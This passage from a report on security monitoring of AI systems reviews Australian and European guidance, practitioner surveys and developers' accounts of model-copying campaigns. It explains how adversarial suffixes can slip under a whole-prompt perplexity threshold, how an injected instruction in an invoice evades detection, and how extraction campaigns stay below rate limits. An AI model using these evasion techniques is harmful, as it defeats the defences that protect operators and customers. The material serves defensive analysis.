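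The Digital Transformation Agency justifies monitoring in its introduction by citing the risk of undetected drift, unsafe behaviour and slow responses to incidents. It also wants agents to produce reasoning logs that people can audit. These aims fit the wider duty to notice harm, whether or not an attacker caused it.

Britain's Code of Practice is voluntary. The closest American equivalent, NIST's catalogue of controls, is mandatory for federal agencies, but NIST has not finished explaining how the controls apply to AI.

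### The Australian security manual

The Australian Signals Directorate also gives Australian agencies more technical advice in its *Information security manual* (2025), which it describes as its "considered advice". In *Using the Information security manual* (2025), the directorate tells organisations to select and tailor controls for each system, so an agency can leave out a control that does not fit its risks.

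The directorate added a group of AI controls in *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025). It recommends that organisations monitor a model's performance metrics and investigate anomalies, limit the rate of queries, and hide exact confidence scores from users. The first recommendation goes further than the logging that EN 304 223 requires, because it includes investigating anomalies. But performance metrics would not reveal someone copying the bank's assistant, so the query limit is more likely to expose that attacker.

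An older control names a particular way of detecting attacks. In September 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) widened it from language models to all generative AI. It recommends that applications evaluate the "sentence perplexity" of users' prompts to find adversarial suffixes, which are strings, often of apparent gibberish, that an attacker adds to a request to make the model misbehave. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of the text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

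perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

Suppose an attacker writes a request of 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, then adds a suffix of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 50, so a detector with a threshold of 100 would let it through. A detector that measured each sentence separately would flag the suffix. It would also flag a customer who pasted in a list of reference numbers, and it would miss the instruction in the doctored invoice because that instruction is written in ordinary English.

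An advisory from Australia's Department of Home Affairs pointed government bodies to the manual and to the Essential Eight, the directorate's short list of basic security measures, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. But the manual's new AI controls do not count towards the Essential Eight, as technology specialist Ghaith Kayed points out in IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. An agency could therefore get a perfect score on the Essential Eight without limiting queries to its models.

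In *ISM March 2026 changes* (2026), the directorate recommends that the board or executive committee be accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision.

### National adoption and certification of EN 304 223

Estonia's version of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the standard EN 304 223, has been valid since 31 December 2025. Slovenia published its version on 6 January 2026. The Slovenian catalogue entry shows that the national stage began on 15 December and finished on 7 January, six weeks ahead of schedule. The Slovenian standards body offers the text in English, with a summary in Slovenian.

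This speed is weak evidence of demand, because national bodies had to publish the standard by the end of September. Adoption gives Slovenian buyers a national document to cite in contracts, but it does not show that any Slovenian company has changed how it runs a model.

Certification would be better evidence, since an assessor would have looked at a real system. The Slovenian entry has a "Get Certified" panel naming three well-known certification companies, but these are sponsored listings and don't show that any of the companies has assessed an AI system against EN 304 223. ETSI's specification for such assessments was still in development in January.

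The NCSC also directs readers to EN 304 223 in a blog post on AI agents, which New Business reprinted. The agency says the standard sets out baseline requirements for AI systems, including agents, and that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. A security agency's endorsement may persuade companies to read the standard, but it is evidence only that people cite it.

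### What surveys measure

The practitioner survey that the British principles cite is the natural baseline for two newer ones. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners, mostly from organisations in Europe or the United States. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) questioned 91 practitioners in 11 countries. The research company Ipsos carried out a much larger survey for DSIT and the Home Office, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

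| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | Whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems | 17% yes |
| Naveed and colleagues, 2025 | 91 practitioners | Whether they monitor machine-learning systems in use | 77% yes |
| DSIT, August to December 2025 | 2,112 businesses, of which 31% used, were adopting or were considering AI | Whether they have security practices or processes for the risks of using AI | 24% of that group yes |

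These figures measure different things, so the table does not show a rise from 17 to 77 per cent. None of them is the share of organisations that look for attacks on their models. Grosse and colleagues asked which security measures organisations had, but the listed answers included documentation, incident response and security testing, not monitoring. The two practitioner surveys therefore do not show how much monitoring has grown.

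The British figure is probably the most useful, because the survey is large and designed to represent businesses across the country. About 7 per cent of all British businesses were in the AI group and had security practices for AI. A third of the group had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The share that looks for attacks is probably smaller still, because a company that only forbids staff to paste customer records into a chatbot could truthfully report having a practice for managing AI risks.

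In DSIT's earlier survey of 350 businesses, about 40 per cent reported some AI-specific security practices. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the fall from 40 to 24 per cent does not show that businesses became more careless. Such figures depend heavily on whom the researchers ask.

### What practitioners notice

Of the 139 people in the 2022 survey, 24 had experienced a circumvention of an AI system. When Grosse and colleagues asked them to describe the worst one, only five descriptions clearly concerned attacks on machine learning, three about evasion and two about poisoning. Most of the others were vague or described data breaches and ordinary attacks, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

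Even among the five, two respondents described self-driving cars that misread images and questioned whether anyone had caused this on purpose. One report of poisoning is much more specific and resembles the bank's trouble with its contractor. It describes employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, who fear being replaced by automation and "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort".

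The survey cannot show how common attacks were, since organisations that never looked for attacks would have had none to report. Two years earlier, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) had reported, from interviews with 28 organisations, that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their models.

The threats have changed more clearly than the defences. In 2022, only one respondent named model copying among their most pressing security problems, and several considered the attack irrelevant because outsiders couldn't query their models. Companies have since opened language models to millions of users, and the largest extraction campaigns involve millions of exchanges. Prompt injection was not among the attacks in the 2022 questionnaire, but practitioners told Naveed and colleagues that they monitored for it.

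The 77 per cent who monitor their systems mostly track accuracy, response times, the load on their computers and changes in the data rather than signs of attack. Some use anomaly detection and security tools to look for attacks and leaks, but Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners monitor privacy and fairness far less often than performance. The sample is also limited, because the researchers recruited most respondents through social media adverts and direct messages, which may have attracted people interested in monitoring, and more than a third lived in Pakistan.

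About three quarters of practitioners who monitored their systems reported faults in live use, compared with roughly half of those who did not monitor. Monitoring may have revealed faults that other teams missed, or teams may have started monitoring after something went wrong.

Naveed and colleagues also asked how long it takes to identify and fix a problem:

| Time | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
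| Less than a day | 16% |
| 1 to 2 days | 44% |
| 3 to 5 days | 23% |
| A week | 4% |
| More than a week | 12% |

These times cover faults of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to attacks. At one query a second, the attacker needs about 28 hours to copy the bank's assistant, so a team that takes two days would finish too late. If the attacker spread the queries over a month, even a team that took a week could interrupt the copying. No time in the table is short enough to stop the payment that the doctored invoice requests.

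### Whether guidance changes behaviour

British businesses seldom turn to official guidance first. When DSIT asked where they looked for advice on cyber security, 1 per cent named the NCSC without prompting. When shown a list of government campaigns and guides, 58 per cent recalled at least one. Of those, 38 per cent had changed something as a result and 46 per cent had done nothing. These figures cover cyber security in general, and there is little reason to expect newer, more specialised AI guidance to do better.

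Businesses can have the controls that security guidance recommends without following the guidance. Only 17 per cent of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, and 5 per cent held it, but 24 per cent had technical controls in all five areas it covers. Many had evidently installed firewalls and updated their software for other reasons. The same may happen with AI. For example, a bank that counts queries per account to control its bills could happen to detect an attempt to copy its model.

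Customers and insurers seem to influence organisations more than the documents alone do. One small technology business told DSIT's interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it". A charity reported that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without the certificate. EN 304 223 could spread the same way once buyers ask for it, but they will need a reliable way to check whether a system conforms.

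Specialists may also learn about attacks informally. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes a study of 12 participants, seven of whom actively kept up with security news. The most popular sources were X and LinkedIn. The study found no evidence that company policies dealt properly with attacks on machine learning, but with so few participants, this finding can only suggest directions for further research.

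### Developers that caught copying campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed account by a developer of attempts to copy its models. It attributed three campaigns to Chinese companies with what it called high confidence:

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and technical data that led to particular researchers |
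| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Technical data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Technical data, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Accounts in the three campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. An account could reach that total in two days without exceeding a limit of 500 a day, so simple rate limits would have caught few of the accounts. Anthropic built tools to identify coordinated accounts, and others to detect attempts to draw out the model's reasoning.

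Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic does not report how long any of the campaigns ran before it noticed them. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of all the exchanges, and a campaign of that size should be the easiest to detect. Even the smallest of the three campaigns was one and a half times the size of the attack on the bank's assistant.

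Google Threat Intelligence Group also recognised the Gemini campaign while it was running, but does not report how many of the more than 100,000 prompts had arrived by then. Google had ways to respond other than blocking. It says that it protected the model's internal reasoning and that some of its defences can make a copied model perform worse.

These reports are good evidence that controls exist and catch some attacks, but they come from companies with an interest in showing that rivals steal from them and that their defences work. However, Anthropic also disclosed that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had got past its checks, which reflects poorly on its defences.

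The accounts do not show that guidance led to the monitoring. Anthropic cites its terms of service, its ban on access from China, national security and competition, but no security guideline. Google says its defences are meant to protect its proprietary technology. Both companies had contributed to the joint guidelines of 2023, under which providers should detect attempts to extract confidential information, so their staff knew the advice. But companies have enough reason to look for copying of their products without such advice. The American agencies' advisory on extraction came out in September 2026, seven months after the two reports, and the companies' experience is at least as likely to have shaped the guidance as the reverse.

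A bank has a weaker incentive to monitor for attempts to copy its assistant, because the bank would pay for the monitoring but the supplier may lose more if someone succeeds.

### Obstacles

About 30 practitioners described the difficulties of monitoring to Naveed and colleagues, and their most common complaint was workload. They mentioned tools that took a long time to learn, the cost of storing and analysing large volumes of data, and false alarms that wore staff out. Others struggled to choose metrics and set thresholds, or to connect monitoring tools to systems not designed to work with them. Teams that ran generative AI often monitored it by hand because they could not find suitable automated tools.

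Much of the guidance leaves organisations to set their own thresholds, which these practitioners found hard. Small organisations have the least help. In the British survey, only 3 per cent of the smallest businesses had someone in an IT role looking after cyber security. One owner told DSIT's interviewers that he might have asked his grandchildren for advice, but that they went "too deep" for him. Specialists also have gaps in their knowledge. In the 2022 survey, 82 per cent of practitioners reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 17 per cent reported knowledge of machine learning, general security and attacks on models.

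The practitioners mentioned privacy less often, but it can put two pieces of official advice in conflict. In June 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate added a control to its manual calling for organisations to securely delete a chat's prompts and outputs when someone removes the chat from an AI application. Kayed warns in his article for IDM that copies may remain in logs and backups, and that organisations will have to reconcile deletion with their duties to keep records.

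If a bank erases every copy of a chat as soon as a customer deletes it, an attacker could use this to destroy evidence. For example, someone could spend an evening trying to make the bank's assistant reveal another customer's balance, then delete the chat. The bank could instead keep a restricted security log for a short, fixed period and tell customers that it does, provided that privacy law allows it.

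Evidence about suppliers that withhold logs is harder to find. One practitioner blamed poor answers on dependence on outside language models, which a customer cannot inspect. In their summary of earlier interviews with 20 practitioners, Naveed and colleagues report that the most prominent problem with live systems was a lack of metrics, logs and user feedback, but they do not say who failed to provide them.

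Many customers may never have asked their suppliers about logs. DSIT found that 15 per cent of British businesses, and 48 per cent of large ones, review the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers. A bank that does not review these risks might learn only after an attack that its supplier deletes the relevant logs after a week or charges extra for them.
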